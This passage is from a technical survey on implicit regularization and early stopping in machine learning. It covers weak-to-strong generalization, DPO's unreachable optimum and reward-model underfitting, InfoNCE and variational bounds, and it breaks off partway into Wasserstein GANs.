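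If the teacher has too few neurons to represent the degree-four part, its labels contain almost no information about that part, and no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise distinguishes errors that the student copies from parts of the task that the teacher cannot represent. Its method trains a network on a small labeled set to predict which weak labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. This filtering can't add information about the parts that the teacher cannot represent.

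These limits apply to a student that starts from zero. A pretrained student may already have learned things that its teacher can't represent, so the limits don't directly apply to Burns and colleagues' experiments.

### Gains without early stopping

An explicit penalty can replace early stopping. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes teachers and students that both use ridge regression and solve their penalized objectives exactly. When the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, the teacher's best penalty is the noise variance times the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For example, it is 0.5 with a noise variance of 1, 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, the student can never outperform the teacher. If it is lower, a student with more examples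 than dimensions can always outperform the teacher by adding a small penalty of its own. A student with fewer examples than dimensions needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

The student in this account supplies the regularization that its teacher lacked. Wu and colleagues found something similar for random feature models with ridge penalties. As the data grow, the student's error often can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's if the teacher is badly tuned, but not if the teacher is well tuned. With a badly tuned teacher, the student's error sometimes falls at the best possible rate even when the teacher's error does not shrink.

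Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can beat even a well-tuned ridge teacher if the student's penalty, unlike ridge, varies across directions in a way that suits the task. They suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could give a real student this kind of advantage.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that whether early stopping matters can depend on the amount of data. In its setting, an input may contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with noise. The teacher can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses when an input has only a hard one. When an input has both, the teacher uses the easy signal to label it correctly, and the student can learn the hard signal from that example.

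With limited data, the student can fit wrong labels by memorizing the noise in individual examples. If it has enough examples to learn the hard signals too, it can match every training label and still beat its teacher. With plenty of data, it learns the easy and hard signals before it memorizes the noise. But once it fits the correct labels well, they have little further effect on training, and the wrong labels on hard examples can make it unlearn the hard signals.

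In simulations with a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, a student trained to convergence on 75 examples did about as well as its teacher, while one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000 examples, the student became nearly perfect early in training but then got worse. Oh and colleagues proved the early success but not the decline. They also trained students for a fixed 300 epochs on modified images of handwritten digits. On average, the students scored 1.4 points below the teacher with 500 images, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. This fits the predicted rise and fall, but the students' accuracy varied between runs by one to four points, so the evidence is weak.

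Pretraining may matter more than either penalties or stopping. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) studied a student reward model whose pretraining has already narrowed the relevant feature direction for each task to a small subspace. The student trains on the teacher's labels for inputs drawn mostly from one task's subspace. They proved that the number of training steps needed depends on the size of this subspace, not on the full number of dimensions.

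In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, suitable neurons in the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction within 10,000 steps. The neurons for another task kept their alignment. With ordinary fine-tuning on true labels and inputs drawn from all directions, the student had not finished learning the task after 20 million steps, and the training had partly overwritten the other task.

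Awano and Suzuki analyze a fixed number of steps, and present the preserved features as a theoretical reason to stop early. They use "surpassing the teacher" to mean that the student keeps abilities the teacher never had. The teacher's errors still limit how accurately the student can find the direction for the teacher's task, so the higher accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured on that task needs a further explanation.

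Some of Burns and colleagues' experiments suggest that pretrained knowledge plays a role. They trained a linear classifier with true labels on the strong model's internal activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, even though many of those labels were wrong.

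On reward modeling, first training the strong model to write the conversations in the data set, without using human preferences, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Adding ideal early stopping brought PGR to 30–40%. Since the gains added up, better use of pretrained knowledge and early stopping seem to address different problems.

### Errors that are easy to copy

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even without early stopping. Capacity alone would suggest the opposite, since a larger model should be better able to copy errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data. The students trained for only a few epochs, which may not have been long enough to copy the errors.

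Human errors may be easier for a strong model to learn than a weak model's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Burns and colleagues warn that such a model might imitate its human supervisors, and that their experiments may therefore make weak-to-strong generalization look easier than it will be.

In the example with two components, if the student learned the first teacher's error at rate 1 instead of 0.01, it would copy the truth and the error together. Early stopping would then reduce the student's squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20, even at the best stopping time.

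## Direct preference optimization and its unreachable optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. If each pair has only one label, as in most preference data, the loss can always fall further, so no amount of training reaches the exact solution, whereas a capable enough student in weak-to-strong training could reach it by copying its teacher. Every DPO model trained on single-label pairs is therefore an approximate solution, and its quality depends on where training stopped and which path it took.

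### Deriving the loss

DPO combines two formulas. One is the exact solution of the KL-penalized reward objective, q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(q(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

A policy therefore implies a reward for every response, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt.

The other formula is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which gives each response a score and sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at

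σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of log 4, or about 1.39, gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance. Because only the gap matters, the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute for a language model, cancels out.

Now replace q with the policy π in training, and write y⁺ for the response that people preferred and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The reward gap that the policy implies is the margin

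h = β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))].

The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(h), which equals log(1 + exp(−h)), over all pairs. It is an ordinary classification loss, so training needs neither reinforcement learning nor new samples from the model.

The older two-stage method fits a reward model to the comparisons with the same loss, then optimizes the policy against that model. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model is optimal, both methods have the same optimal policy.

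### One label and an infinite margin

Suppose people prefer y⁺ with probability p. Averaged over many labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of h = log(p/(1 − p)), which is finite unless everyone agrees. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general version of this result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*.

With a single label, however, the recorded preference is always 100%, and log(1 + exp(−h)) keeps falling as h grows. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimum therefore gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on it. A few more labels often don't help, since three labels all favor the same response 52% of the time when the true preference is 80%.

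For example, let β be 1, and let a prompt have two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model. People prefer the first one 80% of the time, so the intended margin is log 4 and the intended policy gives that response 80% of the time. The training data contain one label, which favors the first response. If gradient flow acts directly on the margin, then

dh/dt = 1/(1 + exp(h)), with h = 0 at the start,

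and integrating gives

h + exp(h) − 1 = t.

| Time | Margin | Probability of first response | Average loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.585 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% | 0.543 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% | 0.924 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 1.381 |

The margin passes log 4 at t ≈ 4.4 and keeps growing. By about t = 29, the policy predicts new labels worse than the untrained model did, although its training loss has fallen the whole time.

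Stopping at t = 4.4 is best only if the label matches the majority view. One time in five, the single label would favor the other response, and training would move the wrong way from the start. Two independent labels agree 68% of the time, so a developer who doesn't know whether the label is typical should aim for a margin of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. Training reaches that margin at t ≈ 1.9.

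For other values of β, if gradient flow acts on the bracketed log-ratio in the definition of h, the margin obeys h + exp(h) − 1 = β²t. The margin therefore grows without bound for every positive β, and β affects only how fast it grows. A smaller β still allows the policy to move further, because the log-ratio is h/β. At t = 1,000, the first response is about a thousand times as likely as the second with β = 1, and about three billion times as likely with β = 0.1.

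### Optima that leave out the good responses

The loss also doesn't determine how the policy distributes most of its probability. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) considered data in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately. They proved that the loss reaches its lowest possible value whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

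Suppose people preferred response A to response B, and nobody compared response C, which is gibberish, with anything. If β = 1 and the reference model gives all three the same probability, two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.054 |
| Mostly gibberish | 1% | 0.000001% | 99% | 0.000001 |

The gibberish policy has a far lower loss because its ratio of A's probability to B's is much higher. If each response had its own adjustable score, implicit regularization would keep gradient descent from finding that policy. Starting from the reference model, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's alone, so A's probability would approach 100%.

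The same parameters determine the probabilities of all of a language model's responses, so this protection is unreliable. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which preferred responses lost probability during DPO training. The KL-penalized objective with finite rewards doesn't have this problem, because it has a single optimum.

### Over-optimization in practice

The classic measurements of over-optimization in DPO used models that are small by current standards. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set. They compared DPO with two other losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summary beat the one in the data set.

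As policies moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, much as they do when a policy over-optimizes a separate reward model. In runs with a weak KL penalty, win rates peaked after only 25% of the data. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards was clearly related to the win rate, so a developer can't use the loss to decide when to stop training. Wills and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason. They prove that a near-optimal loss on new pairs guarantees nearly the best possible accuracy at predicting preferences. But a policy counts as accurate on a pair if it raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, and both probabilities can fall in the process, as they do with the gibberish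 policy.

The infinite margin explains why the DPO loss never halts training, but probably not why quality declined so soon. Quality peaked after 25% of one epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice, so the model couldn't have pushed the same pairs' margins up over repeated visits. SLiC also performed much like DPO, even though its loss is zero once a margin reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues instead point to how little the training pairs constrain the policy, as in the gibberish example.

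With longer training, DPO concentrates on a few difficult pairs. Each pair's gradient has weight σ(−h), where h is the pair's margin, so pairs with large margins contribute less and less. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximated the model as linear in its parameters near the starting point, which turns DPO into logistic regression. If some parameter change gives every pair a positive margin, the change made by training keeps growing, but its direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for a change of a given size. Only the hardest pairs determine that direction.

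To see how close real training gets to this limit, Sasaki and Sato added up the weight that each of 1,000 pairs received over time. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of pairs held 12% of the total weight after one epoch, just above the 10% of an even split, and 52% after three. Two small GPT-2 models took 1,000 epochs to reach 40% and 44%. A one-epoch run therefore stops long before the limit.

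The hardest pairs probably include many whose single label reflects a minority view, so late training may focus on the least reliable data. Robust overfitting in image classifiers similarly began as the network fitted its hardest training images. Sasaki and Sato studied which parameters DPO changes and how well separately trained models combine. They did not study response quality, so this link to over-optimization is untested.

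### The underfitted reward model

The two-stage method fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so its exact solution has the same infinite reward gap. Azar and colleagues argue that it works better in practice because developers never reach that solution. The reward model underfits the labels, its reward gaps stay finite, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

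In the two-response example, a reward model trained on the single label follows the same equation as the DPO margin. If its training ends when the reward gap is log 4, the exact policy for that reward gives the first response 80% of the time at β = 1 and 67% at β = 2. β matters again because the reward gap no longer grows to offset it. On this account, the two-stage method still relies on early stopping or some other regularizer, but applies it to the reward model instead of the policy.

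Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how easily each kind of model fits meaningless labels. They took pairs from HH-RLHF, a data set of human judgments about dialogue, and picked the winner of each training pair at random. They started two models from the same Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, trained one with DPO, and gave the other a reward head, a single extra output that scores a response. Both trained for three epochs with the same optimizer and learning rate, at several values of β.

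The DPO model's training loss fell almost to zero, so it had memorized the random labels. Its loss on the original, meaningful validation labels rose well above the level of random guessing. The explicit reward model's loss stayed near that level on both sets, so it did not fit the random labels.

This supports Azar and colleagues' claim that explicit reward models underfit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layers, since the reward head has about 2,000 parameters and the layer that predicts tokens has about 103 million. DPO's implied reward also sums contributions from every token in a response, often hundreds. But the network beneath the reward head is as large as the DPO model's, so longer training or a higher learning rate might let the reward model memorize the labels too.

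The reward model has other advantages besides underfitting. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B policies in several ways, using a larger "gold" reward model to label the preference pairs and judge the results. One new method replaced DPO's all-or-nothing labels with a mixture of the label and the probability predicted by an explicit reward model.

| Training method | Win rate against the starting model |
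|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% |
| DPO with every label softened to 70% | 71.2% |
| DPO with labels softened by a reward model | 82.7% |
| Three rounds of DPO on new responses ranked by a reward model | 84.3% |

Softening every label to 70% gives a finite optimal margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, but did worse than plain DPO. These policies trained for only one epoch, so plain DPO was far from its infinite optimum. The reward model's probabilities helped more, probably because they distinguish clear preferences from close ones.

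### Is verifying simpler than generating?

A competing account is that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-stage training and DPO have the same solution under three assumptions: both optimize exactly, their reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions, and the policy class contains the optimum. The reward model can't add information, since it learns from the same labels. Any advantage of two-stage training must therefore come from a failure of at least one of these assumptions.

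A later, expanded version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, compares the methods on TL;DR summaries with the same DPO loss throughout. In the two-stage runs, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
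|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not given |
| Two-stage, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage, from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Two-stage training performed best at both model sizes. A second epoch of ordinary DPO also improved the smaller model, so DPO training does not always need to stop within the first epoch.

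Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so training finds a fairly simple reward model. The second stage then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO must search all policies. In support, they found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the policy. Reward models with 1.4 billion parameters also gave the correct labels on new pairs a higher likelihood than DPO models of that size did (0.593 compared with 0.526).

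If this account is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where adding the second stage to a DPO model raised its win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the label depended on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would need to know the reference. The second stage barely changed the score, from 0.354 to 0.352.

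These results fit the account, but underfitting could also explain them. A two-word summary gives DPO only a few tokens over which to build a margin. ROUGE-L always gives the same pair the same label, so the labels contain less random disagreement to memorize. An underfitted reward model would therefore have less of an advantage in both tests.

Swamy and colleagues also argue that DPO's weaker regularization towards the reference model does not explain the gap, since the gap persisted when both methods used the same regularizer. That result does not address underfitting within the reward model. The two accounts are compatible, and both involve implicit regularization. The stated loss does not include a preference for simple reward functions, which Swamy and colleagues suggest may come from the training algorithm or the network's architecture.

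### The case for more exact optimization

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, arguing that DPO is not exact enough. They prove that a generalized DPO loss, which compares many responses using a reward model's scores, minimizes KL(q ‖ π), whereas the original objective minimizes KL(π ‖ q). The order matters because a real model usually can't represent the optimal policy q exactly.

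Minimizing KL(q ‖ π) heavily penalizes a policy for missing any response that q would give, so a policy that can't match q exactly spreads its probability widely, including over some poor responses. Minimizing KL(π ‖ q) penalizes the policy for giving responses improbable under q, so it concentrates on some of the best responses.

Efficient exact optimization (EXO) samples several responses from the starting model. It computes one distribution over them from the policy's log-ratios and another from the rewards, then minimizes the KL divergence between the two in the direction that the original objective requires. As the number of samples grows, the gradient approaches that of the original objective, with the sign reversed because EXO minimizes a loss instead of maximizing an objective.

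Ji and colleagues tested EXO on TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries. The table includes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the same objective.

| Method | Source of training signal | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against preferred summaries in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labels | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Labels | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Generalized DPO | Reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
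| PPO | Reward model | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |

The comparison with a reward model is the better test of exactness, because both DPO and EXO then have finite targets and differ mainly in the order of the KL divergence. EXO's lead of 18.5 points is large, although the two methods shared hyperparameters that may have suited EXO better. (How to compare many preference losses under equal tuning is a separate problem.)

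The version that trains on labels can't be exact in the same sense. A label of 100% would make KL(π ‖ q) infinite, so Ji and colleagues replace it with 1 − ε for a small ε. The best margin is then log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.4 for ε = 0.2 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001. In the two-response example, DPO reaches a margin of 6.9 only at t = 1,000.

EXO therefore has an end point, but early stopping can still help if ε is smaller than the true rate of disagreement. When EXO uses a reward model, the exact solution also includes that model's errors. Ji and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence for many checkpoints, but a developer would still have to choose a checkpoint or tune β.

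### Losses with a finite target

Azar and colleagues show that DPO and the two-stage method both maximize the average log-odds that people prefer the policy's response, minus a KL penalty. Those log-odds are infinite when the preference is certain. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so each pair has a finite target.

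To turn this into a loss on labeled pairs, let u be the log-ratio h/β. The derivation counts each pair in both orders. The target for u is 1/β when the preferred response comes first and 0 when the rejected response comes first. The sum of squared errors, (u − 1/β)² + u², is smallest at u = 1/(2β), so IPO trains u towards that value for every pair.

In the two-response example with β = 1, IPO's target log-ratio is 0.5 for a majority label and −0.5 for a minority label. If people prefer the first response 80% of the time, the average target is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is IPO's optimum with unlimited labels. Errors in single labels can thus cancel out across similar pairs, whereas DPO's targets of plus and minus infinity have no average. IPO is also more cautious by design, since at a log-ratio of 0.3 the model gives the first response 57% of the time instead of 80%.

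IPO reduces the need for early stopping but does not always remove it. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimization, but smaller models still got worse when they moved too far from the reference. IPO's squared loss penalizes a margin that overshoots its target and SLiC's loss does not, which may be why a finite margin helped IPO more. But a finite target doesn't guarantee a better model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, IPO had a win rate of 11.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO.

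Fisch and colleagues take the target from an explicit reward model. They use a squared loss to train the policy so that its implied reward gaps match the reward model's, and a second version uses several reward models to guard against errors. These methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The policy's target is finite as long as the reward model's gaps are finite, so the reward model's training still needs early stopping or another regularizer.

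In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use a loss close to DPO's but train several policies on separate parts of the data. They then generate each response with probability proportional to the lowest value that any policy gives it, after adjusting for each policy's overall scale. In the gibberish example, response C would become likely only if every policy had moved probability to it. The method consistently improved on DPO in tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

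Barla and colleagues consider validation loss an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it is a loose proxy for the quality of responses. Their guarantee against over-optimization does not depend on early stopping, but it assumes a limit on the size of the margins. Their loss has the form −log σ(h + λ), where λ is positive, so it keeps falling as h grows. Unless developers enforce the limit, each policy has the same unreachable optimum as in ordinary DPO, and training still has to end early.

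## Loose bounds on mutual information and Wasserstein distance

Developers can compute the DPO loss exactly, although training never reaches its optimum. Other objectives are too hard to compute, so training uses a lower bound or an estimate. If a method works because it optimizes the stated quantity, a tighter bound or a better estimate should give a better model. Researchers have found that some closer approximations gave worse results in contrastive learning, which trains networks to represent images without labels, and in Wasserstein GANs, which generate images.

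### Mutual information and the InfoNCE bound

Contrastive learning shows a network two views of the same image, such as two different crops, and trains it to recognize that they belong together. The trained network turns each image into a representation, a list of numbers that developers can use for other tasks. The usual explanation for its success was that training maximizes the mutual information between the views. For two variables X and Y, this is

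I(X;Y) = average of log[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))],

where the average runs over real pairs. It is the KL divergence between the distribution of real pairs and the distribution they would have if X and Y were independent. Two independent coin tosses have a mutual information of zero. If one fair coin always matches another, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

Nobody knows these probabilities for images, so training maximizes a lower bound, most often InfoNCE. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) derives it from a general lower bound on KL divergences. InfoNCE takes K pairs and tests how well a function f, called the critic, can pick out the y that belongs to each x. It equals the average of

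log K − log(1 + Σ exp(f(xᵢ,yⱼ) − f(xᵢ,yᵢ))),

where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong candidates. The part subtracted is never negative, so InfoNCE cannot exceed log K, which is about 4.85 for 128 pairs. If the critic scores the right candidate 5 points above each of the others, the bound is 4.23, and if it leads by 10 points, the bound is 4.85. To show a mutual information of 20, InfoNCE would need at least 485 million pairs.

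The bound also underestimates mutual information even when the true value is within this limit. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that if the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, although the logarithmic limit is 2 bits. With 64 candidates, it can reach 1.93 bits.

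### Tighter bounds and worse representations

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested the explanation on handwritten digits. One encoder network represented the top half of each digit, and another represented the bottom half. Training maximized a lower bound on the mutual information between the two representations. A linear classifier then tried to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier given raw pixels was right about 85% of the time, while networks trained on the labels reached about 94%.

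In one experiment, the encoders were invertible, so the input could always be reconstructed from their output. Mutual information was therefore the same for all parameter values, and every encoder maximized it. Training still raised both the bound on mutual information and the classifier's accuracy. Since mutual information was constant, the bound could rise only by becoming tighter, and tightening it made the representation more useful.

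Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible encoder to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognize. The classifier became less accurate on the encoder's output than on raw pixels, although the mutual information between the encoder's input and output was still at its maximum. Similarly, a losslessly compressed image file keeps all the information in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

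The next experiment used ordinary encoders and compared three critics. The bilinear critic multiplies the two representations through a matrix of learned weights. The separable critic passes each representation through its own small network and takes the inner product of the results. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) critic feeds both representations into a single network, so it can learn more complicated relationships and give the tightest bound.

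InfoNCE was close to its limit with all three critics, so its values did not distinguish them. NWJ, a lower bound that can equal the true mutual information if the critic is good enough, was highest with the MLP critic and lowest with the bilinear one. But accuracy was highest for representations trained with the bilinear critic, while those trained with the MLP critic barely beat raw pixels.

A likely reason is that a flexible critic can recognize matching pairs even when the representations are badly organized. A bilinear critic can do so only if the encoders arrange the information simply, which also helps a linear classifier. The critic's limits therefore regularize the encoders.

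The choice of encoder mattered too. Tschannen and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks to the same value of the bound, and the convolutional networks gave clearly better representations, even though the two designs had done equally well when trained on labels. The value of the bound was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the representations.

Instead of information maximization, they propose metric learning, which trains a network to put matching items closer together than mismatched ones. If both views share an encoder and the critic is an inner product, InfoNCE is the same as an existing metric-learning loss, apart from its sign and a constant. On this view, a simple critic is part of the right objective rather than a crude way to estimate mutual information. Whether its effect counts as implicit regularization then depends on whether the stated objective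 is taken to be information maximization or metric learning.

This account also fits the common practice of choosing difficult wrong candidates, which invalidates the bound. InfoNCE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only if the pairs are independent, and Tschannen and colleagues show that it can otherwise exceed the true value. Earlier work on speech found that wrong candidates from the same speaker, which are not independent, gave better representations than candidates from many speakers. Choosing difficult wrong candidates is also standard in metric learning.

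The critic experiments used half-images of digits and evaluated representations only with a linear classifier. A more powerful classifier might recover information that a linear one can't use, so the results concern how accessible the information is, not how much the representations contain.

### A more accurate estimator

Changing the critic alters both the tightness of the bound and the training signal to the encoders. Ryu and colleagues improved the estimate with less effect on the rest of training. InfoNCE scores each candidate by the exponential of f and only compares these scores with each other, so multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the objective unchanged. The critic therefore doesn't learn how strongly a pair is related in absolute terms. Their version sets the scale by adding an "anchor", an extra answer meaning that none of the candidates match.

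The anchor greatly improved the estimates, which followed the true mutual information more closely than those of existing methods on Gaussian data, digit images and text. The critic was also the best of those tested at predicting which proteins interact. But the anchor made almost no difference to the image representations that Ryu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, where linear classification accuracy was 65.74% with the anchor and 65.98% without it.

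This is the cleaner test of the information explanation, and it suggests that the tightness of the bound is irrelevant rather than harmful. It also shows that tighter bounds are not always worse. More candidates raise the limit on InfoNCE, which allows a tighter bound, yet using one candidate at a time instead of 255 lowered accuracy from 65.74% to 61.69%.

Ryu and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning works by learning structured density ratios. The density ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)·p(y)) measures how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance. A simple critic has to build this ratio, or its logarithm, from one representation of each view, which forces the representations to capture what the views share. This explanation is close to the metric-learning one, and InfoNCE remains a good training loss under both. In Ryu and colleagues' comparison of five losses, InfoNCE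 gave the highest accuracy.

### Choosing a looser bound on purpose

Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, defend the information view as a way to understand and improve these methods. They show that several popular, seemingly different algorithms all maximize lower bounds on the mutual information between views. This led them to drop some constants that earlier developers had tuned for one data set, and the change raised one method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.3% to 81.2%.

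Wu and colleagues also show that without image augmentations such as cropping, the loss stays the same if the representations are shuffled among the images, so some of its optima are useless. Networks trained without augmentation did much worse, but their representations still carried some useful information. They suggest that the architecture and implicit regularization from stochastic gradient descent may favor some optima over others.

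Wu, Mosse and colleagues deliberately loosened the bound in a follow-up, *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), by choosing wrong candidates that resemble the right one. In the earlier example with 128 pairs, if these harder candidates shrink the critic's lead from 5 points to 2, the bound falls from 4.23 to 1.95. Their "Ring" method leaves out candidates that are too easy and also the very closest ones, which may show the same thing as the original image. The table gives linear classification accuracy before and after adding Ring to three existing methods.

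| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance discrimination | 81.2% → 83.9% | 60.4% → 62.3% | 61.4% → 64.3% | 43.2% → 48.4% |
| Contrastive multiview coding | 85.6% → 87.6% | 56.0% → 56.0% | 63.8% → 66.4% | 48.2% → 50.4% |
| Momentum contrast | 83.1% → 86.1% | 59.1% → 61.5% | 63.8% → 65.2% | 52.8% → 54.6% |

Ring helped in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the looser bound is a more biased estimate of mutual information but has lower variance, which may make the gradients less noisy. Harder candidates may also help the network learn finer details, such as the fur patterns that distinguish breeds of cat.

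The experiment can't separate these explanations, but looseness alone does not seem to be enough. Ring normally starts with easy candidates and makes them harder during training. When Wu and colleagues used hard candidates from the start, instance discrimination reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10, barely above the original 81.2%, although the bound was still looser than InfoNCE.

### Tighter bounds with noisier gradients

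A loose bound can also help for a reason that has nothing to do with regularization. A variational autoencoder consists of a generative network, which produces data x from hidden variables z, and an inference network, which guesses z from x. Training should maximize log p(x), the log-probability of the data, but computing it would require adding up every possible z. The standard lower bound is

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

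where q is the inference network's guess and p(z|x) is the correct distribution of z. The importance-weighted version draws K guesses, averages the ratios p(x,z)/q(z|x), and takes the logarithm of that average. The bound gets tighter as K grows.

Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, showed that increasing the number of guesses, K, harms the inference network's training. With very many guesses, the bound is close to log p(x) however good the guesses are, so the inference network gets almost no gradient. Its average gradient shrinks as 1/K, while the noise shrinks only as 1/√K. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K, and going from 1 guess to 64 cuts it by a factor of eight. For the generative network, the gradient does not vanish, and for large K the ratio grows as √K.

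"Tighter Variational Bounds Are Not Necessarily Better" tests training the generative and inference networks on different bounds, using images of digits and 64 latent samples per image. The generative network trained on the tight bound that used all 64 samples together, and the inference network trained on the average of four looser bounds that used 16 samples each. On new images, the final value of the 64-sample bound was −85.68, compared with −86.11 when both networks trained on that bound (higher is better). The estimated log-probability of the data was about the same for both methods.

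Training with the looser bound thus gave a better value of the tighter bound. The approximate method did better because it optimized the stated objective more successfully in the same training, not because that objective differs from the goal. Tighter bounds usually help the generative network, so the generative model's usefulness does not depend on loose bounds. *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) examines the same problem in deep Gaussian processes.

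### Wasserstein GANs and their critics

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In the original version, the generator could get almost no gradient when the second network became too good at telling them apart. Wasserstein GANs were meant to fix this by minimizing the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions.

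The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two batches with equal numbers of images, it is the average distance between paired images under the best possible pairing. For example, the batches {0, 10} and {1, 12} are 1.5 apart, because the best pairing moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 12. An equivalent definition is the largest possible value of

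average f(real images) − average f(generated images),

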